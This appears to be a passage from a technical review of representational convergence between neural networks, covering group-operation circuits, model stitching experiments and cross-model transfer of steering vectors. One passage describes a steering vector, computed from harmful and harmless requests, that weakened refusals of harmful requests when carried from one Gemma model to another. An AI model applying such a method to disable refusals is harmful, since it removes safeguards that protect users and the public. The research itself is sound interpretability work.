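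In their account, the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method becomes the clock algorithm. To test this, they removed the part of the hidden layer that encodes the product of the main type of matrix. The network's loss (its prediction error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

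Several types of matrix would work for a given group, and 50 networks that differed only in their random starting point varied in which types they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow the same general principles, and against strong universality, in which they also learn the same features and circuits. On this account, two networks trained in the same way on the same data can share a general method but have different internal variables.

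In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with reorderings of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort reorderings into sets, such as all those that put item 5 in position 1. A neuron's inputs from the two reorderings cancel out when their combination belongs to the neuron's set, so an active neuron rules that set out. For five items, 25 such neurons are enough to identify the answer. Stander and colleagues also tested their account with causal experiments.

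Two teams had therefore proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network, each with support from interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). The matrices described by Chughtai and colleagues rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors within the network, which connects them with the sets described by Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used this more complete account to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running the network on every input. For reorderings of five items, they guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of their networks, with weaker guarantees for the rest. The earlier accounts gave no useful bounds.

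This episode shows that two published explanations can look like different algorithms when each describes only part of the same algorithm. It is poor evidence that networks compute differently, because the teams disagreed about networks of the same kind.

### Evidence from images and language

Kumar, Clune and colleagues give a more visual example of networks that produce the same output with different internals in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each pixel's color from its coordinates. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. The team used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the hidden neurons behaved very differently. In the evolved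 network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

This shows that networks can have nearly the same function without sharing a computation. It is weaker evidence about how often two conventionally trained models differ in this way, because one network in each pair came from an unusual process and each network only had to produce one picture.

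Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, report that small differences between representations in language models can have large effects. The convergence in the title is between two uses of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" or "mouse", within one model, rather than between models. They made this comparison separately in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B.

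In all three models, the two uses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer again in the late layers. In Qwen, for example, the median cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42. But the models' next-token predictions grew further apart and differed most in the late layers. The team then swapped activations between the two contexts and let the model finish its computation. After swaps in late layers, about 95 percent of the model's ten most likely tokens matched those for the context that supplied the activations, compared with 23 to 41 percent after swaps in early layers.

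As in the first example with $u$ and $v$, a difference that barely affects the geometry can determine the output. But some of the rise in the swapping results is automatic, because a late swap leaves few layers in which other information could change the prediction. Some of the example sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word, as in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "bank" are the same in both sentences, and swapping them cannot change the output. For such pairs, any effect must come from a swap at a later word.

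The study has a little evidence that models differ in which layers they depend on, which comes from setting the activations of one layer to zero. In Llama, this removed at least 95 percent of the difference between predictions in every group of layers, but reduced the distance between representations by only 4 to 14 percent. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both effects were large in early layers and small in late ones. The team concludes that the models resolve ambiguity equally well while depending on different layers. This is suggestive, but zeroing a layer puts a model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and models may differ in how much this disrupts them. The team did not test moving activations from one model into another.

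### Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

Another general argument, which Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle in 2024, holds that networks solving difficult tasks should compute alike. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more similar those networks have to be. This principle is consistent with the variety among toy networks, because modular addition is easy for a network with hundreds of neurons and should therefore have many solutions. Predicting text from the whole web is far harder and might have many fewer.

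In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this idea into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts one layer's activations exactly into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Their first main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron whose nonlinearity the task uses has its own counterpart in the other network.

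The reason is easiest to see for neurons with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of such a neuron bends where its input crosses zero. An affine map can stretch or tilt the activations but cannot straighten a bend, so the two networks can match after the nonlinearity only if their bends are in the same places. The share of neurons in layer $\ell$ of the first network that have a counterpart is at least

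$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number that any network with that architecture must use there to bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires 80, at least 80 percent match. If the layer has 1,000 neurons, the difficulty of the task guarantees a match for only 8 percent.

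Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they must be weakly aligned at every earlier layer, an effect they call zippering. They prove approximate versions of both results and conclude that convergence between networks is probably inevitable for hard tasks, and that the choice of similarity measure then matters little.

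If large models met these conditions, the case for shared computation would be strong, since models whose neurons matched at every layer would come close to having the same circuit. But a high alignment score doesn't establish weak alignment. The models with activations $(10u,\,v_1)$ and $(10u,\,v_2)$ have a CKA of 0.9999, but no affine map turns one model's activations into the other's, because $v_2$ can't be computed from $u$ and $v_1$. The models with $(u,\,v)$ and $(10u,\,v/10)$ score only 0.71, although their weak alignment is perfect.

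The theorems also assume networks with similar layered architectures and little spare capacity. Vision and language models differ in their inputs and tasks, and research on pruning suggests that many networks work almost as well with a large share of their neurons removed. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge more, but the guarantee from task difficulty weakens as a layer gets wider, unless the task also gets harder.

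### Several valid descriptions of one network

Comparing the algorithms of two networks would be easier if each network had only one correct description. Méloux and colleagues tested whether this is true, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. In their main illustration, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned XOR, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds.

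The team searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then interpreted the neurons in each part. They found many such circuits, and each had several interpretations that fitted its activations. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each with more than one choice of neurons.

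If one researcher finds algorithm P in network A and another finds algorithm Q in network B, the networks may still be identical, because both algorithms might fit both networks. The networks may also differ in ways that P doesn't describe, even if both researchers find P. A fair comparison should therefore test the same candidate algorithms on both networks, with the same rules for choosing neurons.

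It is unclear how serious this problem is for large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it allows few distinct swaps, and a richer task would rule out more explanations. But a large model also has many more groups of neurons in which a search could find a match by luck. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria that might single out one explanation. They also discuss a more pragmatic standard, which only requires an explanation to predict a network's behavior or help people control it. Under that standard, two models can share a computation for a particular purpose if the same interventions on corresponding variables change their outputs in the same way, even if other descriptions fit them equally well.

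## Joining two models with a trained layer

Model stitching tests whether one model can work with another model's representations. An experimenter connects the early layers of one model, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. The halves rarely fit together as they are, because even two copies of a network trained from different starting points arrange their activations differently. A small trained layer between the halves makes the conversion:

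1. Train both models in the usual way, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut each model at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a new layer between the halves. This is normally an affine map, $T(z)=Wz+b$, where $z$ is the sender's activation vector.
4. Train only $W$ and $b$, usually so that the joined model gives the correct labels.
5. Measure the joined model's accuracy on new data and subtract it from the intact receiver's accuracy. The difference is the stitching penalty.

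If the receiver classifies 94 percent of images correctly by itself and 92 percent with the sender's early layers, the penalty is 2 percentage points. In image networks, the new layer usually applies the same map at every position in the image, so it can recombine features at a position but can't move information between positions.

### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet. The senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on the scene photographs of Places, or on a mixture of the two. Without a trained layer, the joined networks were wrong more than 99 percent of the time. With one, their error rates were much closer to the intact AlexNet's 43 percent:

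| Cut at | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable, even when they came from a network trained on a different task. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic descriptions of images and later layers are more specific to the task.

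Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether good networks end up alike (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or each training run produces its own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" scenario). When they joined pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting points, the penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer. Networks trained without labels also worked as senders for networks trained with labels. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

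Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. In a network that distinguishes ten classes, early layers trained only to separate animals from objects worked about as well as its original ones, as long as the cut was in the first half of the network.

These results looked like good evidence for convergence, because there is no obvious reason a simple map would connect networks with incompatible internals. Bansal and colleagues also checked that the new layer wasn't learning the task by itself by using an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially for late cuts. But retraining all of the receiver's remaining layers could give good accuracy even with a random sender, which is why the new layer has to be simple.

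### What stitching adds to a similarity score

The receiver's later layers must produce an output from the sender's activations, so a stitching result, unlike a similarity score, depends on what those layers use.

The models from the previous section with activations $(10u,\,v_1)$ and $(10u,\,v_2)$ have a CKA of 0.9999, but each uses its second number to answer. No stitching layer could recover $v_2$ from the first model's activations, so the joined model would match the receiver's answers only half the time. The models with activations $(u,\,v)$ and $(10u,\,v/10)$ have a CKA of only 0.71, but a stitching layer can undo the rescaling exactly. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can ignore them.

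Stitching is still a weaker test than it appears, because the trained layer can translate between unrelated codes. Suppose that the sender gives nearly the same vector to every image in a class. Call these vectors $m_1,\dots,m_K$ for the $K$ classes, and choose vectors $t_1,\dots,t_K$ that make the receiver output the right labels. If no $m_c$ is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), then some affine map satisfies

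$$T(m_c)=t_c\quad\text{for every class } c.$$

In two dimensions, this means that an affine map can carry any triangle onto any other. It doesn't matter how the sender sorted the images into classes, or whether the $t_c$ resemble the receiver's normal activations. The restriction to one map per image position makes such a translation harder in convolutional networks but doesn't rule it out.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs in small image networks that stitching can work even when the two layers don't hold matching intermediate results. They could feed the output of a sender's late layers into a receiver's much earlier layers and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the trained layer was finding different representations that happened to give similar results.

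### Joining models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this suspicion with networks whose information they could control, using handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. The receiver had learned to name digits whose backgrounds were random colors, so it had to rely on shape. One sender had learned to name background colors from images with no digits.

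The team trained the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had the same background color. With a cut before the first main block of layers, the joined network was 99.9 percent accurate, compared with 97.8 percent for the intact receiver. By the usual standard, a network that had learned only color was fully compatible with one that relied on shape.

The color network might have passed along the digit's shape even though it had never learned to use it. To rule this out, the team used a receiver trained on gray digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colored images that contained no shapes, with each color standing for a digit. Accuracy was 100 percent at every cut, compared with the receiver's 99.0 percent on real digits.

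They then replaced the sender with clustered noise. For each class they picked a random vector and made many noisy copies of it. A stitching layer could connect these vectors to the digit network too. The team repeated the experiment with larger networks, including one trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures force a network to rely on shape, and one trained to recognize ten bird species from pictures of their songs. The table shows accuracy in percent:

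| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) to birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

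The noise result means that the receiver's later layers can decode almost any well-separated code. It doesn't mean that noise represents photographs better, since well-separated clusters are easier to sort than photographs. When Smith and colleagues added enough noise to make the clusters overlap, accuracy fell. They conclude that stitching mostly detects whether the sender's activations form clusters that match the labels.

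Using a random, untrained network as the sender shows that the stitching layer isn't doing the classification by itself. An untrained network doesn't sort images by class, so the layer has no clusters to translate. This control is not sufficient, because a sender that sorts images by an irrelevant cue will still pass the stitching test.

In another experiment, the team cut a digit network, stitched it back to itself, and trained the layer with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The joined network often matched the original's accuracy, especially when the cut was late. In these cases the layer could not simply have been restoring the activations the receiver normally gets, because those would have produced a 7.

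Making the layer simpler did not separate good matches from bad ones. With a penalty on large weights strong enough to dominate the training loss, a color network still worked as the sender for a digit network, with at least 99.9 percent accuracy at every cut. A penalty 10 times stronger reduced accuracy at some cuts, but it also reduced accuracy when the team stitched the color network to itself.

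Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Smith and colleagues trained the layer on a different task from the receiver's in several of these experiments, which is open to objection. They acknowledge this and explain that they did it to rule out leaks. The first color experiment followed the standard procedure more closely, and its result was also misleading. These results do not show that the networks in the earlier studies used different information. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may well use much the same cues, but a low stitching penalty is weak evidence that they do.

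The results also undermine the use of stitching to rank representations. The digit and color networks each improved when given the other's early layers, so each would count as better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 percent, so training the layer can improve accuracy even without a second network.

### Four ways to train the layer

One possible remedy is to train the layer on something more demanding than the correct labels. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare four objectives:

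- *Matching labels.* The joined model should give the correct label for each image.
- *Matching outputs.* It should give the same probabilities as the intact receiver, including the receiver's mistakes.
- *Matching activations at the cut*, also called direct matching. The layer's output should equal the receiver's own activations at that point.
- *Matching later layers*, which the team introduces as functional latent alignment. The activations should match at the cut and in the layers after it, up to the one before the classifier.

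Suppose $a_l(x)$ is the intact receiver's activation vector at layer $l$ for input $x$, and $\hat a_l(x)$ is the joined model's. With a cut at layer $j$ of a receiver with $k$ layers, functional latent alignment minimizes the average over inputs of

$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} c_l\,\frac{\|\hat a_l(x)-a_l(x)\|}{\|a_l(x)\|},\qquad \sum_l c_l=1.$$

The weights $c_l$ are equal by default. Dividing by the length of $a_l(x)$ keeps layers with large activations from dominating.

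Training the joining layer to match labels or outputs can be too lenient a test, because the layer can succeed with activations that the receiving model never normally produces. Training it to match the receiving model's activations directly can be too strict, because this penalizes errors that don't affect the later layers. Lenc and Vedaldi found this trade-off earlier, when they fitted layers to compensate for upside-down images. From the third layer onward, training on labels gave far fewer classification errors, although direct matching reproduced the activations more closely. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) nevertheless favors direct matching as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behavior.

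Athanasiadis and colleagues tested all four objectives with a receiver trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from another starting point, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on images with added pixels whose color indicated the class. The last network had learned to rely on those pixels and did little better than chance on ordinary images.

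With late cuts, all four objectives gave high similarity, even for the sender that relied on the pixels. The stricter objectives probably fail here because the receiver's late activations are also clustered by class. An affine map from the sender's clusters to the receiver's can then come close to the receiver's real activations, even if the sender's clusters are based on a different cue.

The trained layer could also learn to use a cue that neither network had learned to use. The team joined a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 receiver and trained the layer on images with the telltale pixels. They then moved the pixels to images of other classes and measured how much the joined model's agreement with the receiver fell. By this measure, the layer used the pixels under every objective.

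### Different inputs with the same representation

The remedy that Athanasiadis and colleagues propose changes the training images instead of the objective. It checks whether differences that the sender discards also make no difference to the receiver:

1. Take a training image $x$ and record the sender's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender gives it nearly the same activations. Call the result $x'$.
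3. Train the stitching layer on such images, using the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Test the joined model on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender uses only color and the receiver only shape. The image $x$ shows a 0 on a red background, and $x'$ is a shapeless pattern that produces the same activations in the sender. The receiver's response to $x'$ will be more or less arbitrary, and the layer has to learn to reproduce it. Since the layer gets the same input for $x$ and $x'$, the joined model will give this arbitrary response to $x$ as well. If both networks treated $x$ and $x'$ alike, training on $x'$ instead of $x$ would do no harm.

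With this method, agreement between the pixel-based sender and the receiver quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper, and it fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's. The layer also used the unfamiliar pixels much less, often almost not at all. The method can't help when the training objective is to match labels, because $x'$ keeps the label of $x$ and the receiver's response to $x'$ isn't used in training.

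No objective was best for every architecture. In transformers, matching outputs generally gave the highest similarity but also relied more on the unfamiliar pixels. In one large vision transformer, this objective failed to recover a good match even when the sender and receiver were the same network, so its low scores there are hard to interpret.

This test may also be too strict. The images $x'$ start as noise and need not look like anything the networks would normally receive, so two networks could process photographs in the same way and still fail the test. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the highest agreement between networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They cite earlier work which found that the input differences an ordinary network ignores are peculiar to that network, and that this training makes them less so. They acknowledge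 that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the method against. All their experiments use image classifiers.

### A bound on the stitching error

Direct matching is strict, but it comes with a guarantee. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove that if a linear map can predict the receiver's activations well from the sender's, the joined model can't do much worse than the receiver. Their bound can be written as

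$$R_{\text{stitch}}\le\Bigl(\sqrt{R_2}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $R_2$ is the intact receiver's mean squared error on the task, and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ is the joined model's error with the best linear stitching layer. $\tilde A$ is the mean squared error of the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's. The receiver's later layers can magnify the distance between two activation vectors by at most a factor of $\kappa$.

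The proof sums two errors. The receiver's outputs differ from the correct answers by a root mean square of $\sqrt{R_2}$. Replacing its activations with the linear prediction moves the outputs by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$. For example, if $R_2=0.04$, $\kappa=2$ and $\tilde A=0.01$, the joined model's mean squared error is at most $(0.2+0.2)^2=0.16$.

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, a finite $\kappa$, and a receiver that is already the best of its kind for the task. It also concerns the best map over the full input distribution, which an experimenter can only estimate from a sample. The bound is weak when $\kappa$ is large, as it can be after many layers.

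Insulla and colleagues describe the theorem as bounding stitching error by kernel alignment, but $\tilde A$ is not the CKA score. In terms of eigenmodes, the independent patterns of variation used earlier to break down CKA,

$$\tilde A=\sum_j \mu_j\Bigl(1-\sum_i (u_i^\top v_j)^2\Bigr),$$

where $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the receiver's patterns and their variances, and $u_i$ are the sender's patterns. CKA uses the same overlaps but also weights them by the sender's variances. These don't matter here, because a linear map can stretch the sender's directions freely. For the models with $(10u,\,v_1)$ and $(10u,\,v_2)$, $\tilde A$ is 1, because the map can't predict $v_2$ at all. For those with $(u,\,v)$ and $(10u,\,v/10)$, it is 0. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee a low stitching error unless it is 1 or the later layers are insensitive to whatever the map fails to predict.

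Insulla and colleagues also note that good alignment guarantees good stitching, but not the reverse. The clustered noise shows that good stitching can occur without good alignment.

A second result from the paper explains why late cuts often succeed. If the receiver's remaining layers are linear, the lowest stitching error equals the sender's error with its own best linear output layer. The receiver's weights don't affect this minimum, because the trained layer can cancel them and substitute others. A cut just before a linear classifier therefore tests only how well a linear classifier can predict the labels from the sender's activations.

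### Controls for a convincing result

These failures suggest several checks for anyone using stitching to argue that two models are alike:

- **A random first half.** An untrained sender should give a large penalty. If it doesn't, the trained layer is probably learning the task.
- **The receiver stitched to itself.** This shows how much accuracy the training of the layer adds or removes when the two models are identical.
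- **Clustered noise or shifted labels.** If random clusters or wrong labels work as well as the real sender, success at that cut says almost nothing about shared information.
- **Held-out changes to the inputs.** The experimenter should separate cues that occur together in the training images, for instance by testing with digits on the wrong background colors. A joined model that follows the color is not using the information that the intact digit network uses.
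- **Agreement on each input.** Two models can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes, so the joined model's outputs should be compared with the receiver's one input at a time.
- **Several objectives and starting points.** A failure may only mean that training missed a good map. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) for the finding that the layer's starting values affect the final match.

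If two models pass all of these, they probably carry much the same usable information at the cut, at least for the inputs tested. They could still have computed that information differently, as the network and the lookup table in the previous section did. To find such a difference, the experimenter would have to cut the models earlier or intervene on the steps before the cut.

Training on the task causes many of these problems. Some experiments with language models avoid it by injecting one model's states into another or by fitting maps that carry sparse features between models.

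## Steering one model with a direction found in another

Experiments that transfer steering directions train the map between the two models only to predict one model's activations from the other's on ordinary text. The experimenter then uses the map to transfer a single vector for a behavior that this training didn't target.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behavior in a chosen way, for example toward answering in French or away from refusing requests. A typical transfer test goes like this:

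1. Choose two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless requests. Run the source model on both, record its activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector $v_S$.
2. Run both models on the same ordinary text and fit an affine map, $T(h)=Wh+b$, that predicts the target model's activations from the source's.
3. Carry the vector across by computing $Wv_S$, and rescale it to a suitable length.
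4. Add it to the target's activations at a chosen layer while the target responds to new prompts.
5. Compare the target's behavior with its behavior without steering, and with the effect of a native vector, meaning one computed from the target's own activations.

### Why the bias term should drop out

A steering vector is a difference between two states, so the map's constant shift $b$ cancels:

$$T(h_1)-T(h_2)=(Wh_1+b)-(Wh_2+b)=W(h_1-h_2).$$

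Most studies apply no bias when they transfer a vector between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit a bias but leave it out for this step. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) do the same in *PRISM*, explaining that a direction has no origin. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) use a map without a bias in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*.

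The exception is *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), whose formula adds the bias to the carried vector, which shifts every concept's vector by the same amount. Suppose $Wv_S=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,4)$. The result is $(3,4)$, about 53 degrees away from the right direction. The vector for the opposite concept becomes $(-3,4)$, which has a cosine of 0.28 with the first one when it should be −1. The paper doesn't give the size of the bias relative to the carried vectors, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the results.

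### From a small Gemma model to a larger one

Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map connects the representations of two models that share training data and a tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into tokens). They tested this with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, language models from the same family with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fitted the map on 10 million tokens of general text, adding some chat data for the versions trained to follow instructions.

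They first tested refusals. They computed a steering vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, added it at various strengths while the model answered harmful requests, and had GPT-4.1 rate each response as harmless or harmful. A vector transferred from the small model to the large one, or from the large to the small, weakened refusals about as much as the receiving model's own vector. Each point in their plots averages only 15 responses.

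The second test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, the test measured how strongly the 9B model preferred the answer showing the trait, once with its own vector and once with the vector carried over from the 2B model. The two sets of scores had average correlations between 0.73 and 0.98.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Bello and colleagues computed them across questions at each steering strength, using two sets of scores from the same 9B model on the same questions. If neither vector did anything, the correlation would be exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the native vector raised every score by the same amount and the carried vector had no effect. The paper also reports small squared differences between the two sets of scores. Squared differences can reveal the second case, but the paper doesn't compare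 them with the differences for an unsteered model.

### A map fitted on output embeddings

Lee and colleagues fitted their map to the two models' output embeddings, without running either model on any text. An output embedding, or unembedding, is a vector that a language model stores for each token. The model compares its last hidden state with each of these vectors, and the larger the inner product, the more likely it is to produce that token. Using 100,000 tokens, the team found the linear map that best turns the source's output embeddings into the target's. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle layers.

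There was reason to expect a direction found in one model to steer another. Within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens' output embeddings correlate strongly across models. In the larger Llama models, which store separate input embeddings, the correlation is high for output embeddings but low for input embeddings.

For Llama 3, the team steered the 8B model with vectors from the 1B and 3B models on seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal, and a preference for immediate rewards. The model had to choose between two answers marked (a) and (b), one of which showed the behavior. In most cases, its choices changed with steering strength much as they did with its own vector. For GPT-2, the team subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. Vectors from other models usually reduced toxicity about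 as much as the model's own.

Lee and colleagues also explain why the transfer might work. Adding token $i$'s output embedding $u_i$ to the last hidden state makes that token more likely. Transformers add each layer's output to a running total, so a vector that enters at an earlier layer can partly survive to the end. Suppose the steering vector is roughly a weighted sum of the source's output embeddings, and the map carries each one to its counterpart in the target. Then

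$$v_S\approx\sum_j c_j\,u_j^S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wv_S\approx\sum_j c_j\,u_j^T,$$

and the carried vector favors the same words in the target as in the source. For instance, when the team carried the vector for immediate rewards from the 8B model to the 3B model, the nearest output embeddings included "simpler" and "immediate". At a later layer, the nearest ones to the reversed vector included "waiting".

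This could make a transfer succeed even if the models share little besides how they turn a final state into words. The explanation is especially plausible for toxicity, where favoring or suppressing particular words may be enough. It works less well for the two-choice questions, because the team shuffled the order of the answers. Making "immediate" more likely doesn't determine whether the model answers (a) or (b), so later layers must connect the steering vector with the content of the two options.

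### Twenty languages

Chen and colleagues used a behavior that would be hard to produce by accident. They computed steering vectors for 20 European languages from translated parliamentary proceedings, carried them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, and counted how often the larger model answered English prompts in the intended language. Without steering, it did so at most 1 percent of the time. Some of the results, in percent of responses:

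| Language | Native vector | Carried vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, native vectors worked on about 32 percent of prompts and carried ones on about 22 percent, but the two kinds worked best in mostly different languages. Each worked on more than half of the prompts in six languages, and only German and Spanish were in both sets.

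The failures on Greek and Czech may come from the map rather than from a difference in how the models represent those languages. The team fitted the map on web text that is mostly English, and transfer worked better for languages that appear more often in it. A map fitted on little Greek could easily fail to transfer the Greek direction even if both models have one. Greek transferred better from the 9B model to the 2B model, reaching 48 percent, compared with 85 percent for the 2B model's own vector.

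The French result is also hard to interpret, since a native vector ought to work at least as well as one transferred from another model. Perhaps the native French vector was poor, or was applied at an unsuitable strength or layer. In any case, a native vector is an imperfect standard for judging transfer.

Transfer was weaker for instructions about the format of a response. No transferred vector did better than the native one. Vectors transferred from the small model to the large one generally did poorly, though some worked better than no steering. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the markers that separate turns in a chat, which the map's training text did not include. Some instructions also had only about 10 pairs of examples, so their steering vectors were probably noisy.

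### Carrying sparse features

The same maps can transfer a sparse autoencoder's whole dictionary of features between models. The autoencoder uses one set of vectors to detect features in an activation vector and another to rebuild the activation. Chen and colleagues apply a small model's autoencoder to a larger model by mapping the larger model's activations into the small model's activation space, running the autoencoder, and mapping the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the larger model.

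The carried autoencoders were much better than random but clearly worse than the originals. For the Gemma pair, the share of variance that the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 0.21 in the small model to 0.42 in the large one. For GPT-2 Small and Medium, it rose from 0.11 to 0.39. One reason is that a carried autoencoder can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has. For the Pythia pair, however, starting from the smaller model's features reduced the computation needed to train a good autoencoder for the larger model by 30 to 50 percent.

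To see which features transfer best, the team estimated how much each contributes to predicting the next token and correlated these contributions between the two models. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

The team also tested how one carried feature affects later attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, the feature makes a later head attend mainly to the marker that starts the text, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the carried feature's contribution to a later head's input reduced that head's attention to the marker, as expected if the feature had the same role. But the feature also had the opposite effect elsewhere in GPT-2 Medium, which the team could not explain. This test comes closer to showing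 shared computation than a change in the final output would, but it covers only one feature.

Bello and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders to argue that the two Gemma models share features, but this argument is much weaker. They fitted a linear map from the 16,384 feature vectors of the 9B model to those of the 2B model, pairing the features by their position in the list. The total error was about 114, which they consider small. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is usual, predicting zero for everything would give an error of $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. The 9B model's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so a map fitted to completely unrelated features would have an error of about

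$$128\sqrt{1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}}\approx 113.$$

The reported error is therefore about what chance would give. Random matrices gave larger errors in the paper's comparison, but possibly only because their entries were larger. The result doesn't rule out shared features, since nothing makes two separately trained autoencoders list the same features in the same order.

### How transfer supports convergence

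The map in these experiments summarizes how the target model's states correlate with the source model's. It isn't trained to produce French answers or reduce refusals. If a direction that changes the source's behavior still has the intended effect when mapped into the target, the correlation has captured something that the target's later layers respond to.

An alignment score can't establish this. The two models from earlier with activations $(10u,\,v_1)$ and $(10u,\,v_2)$ have a CKA close to 1, but a linear map fitted on enough data would send the direction for $v_1$ to zero, because $v_1$ predicts nothing in the second model. The transfer would correctly fail, unless the experimenter rescaled the remaining noise to a full-length steering vector.

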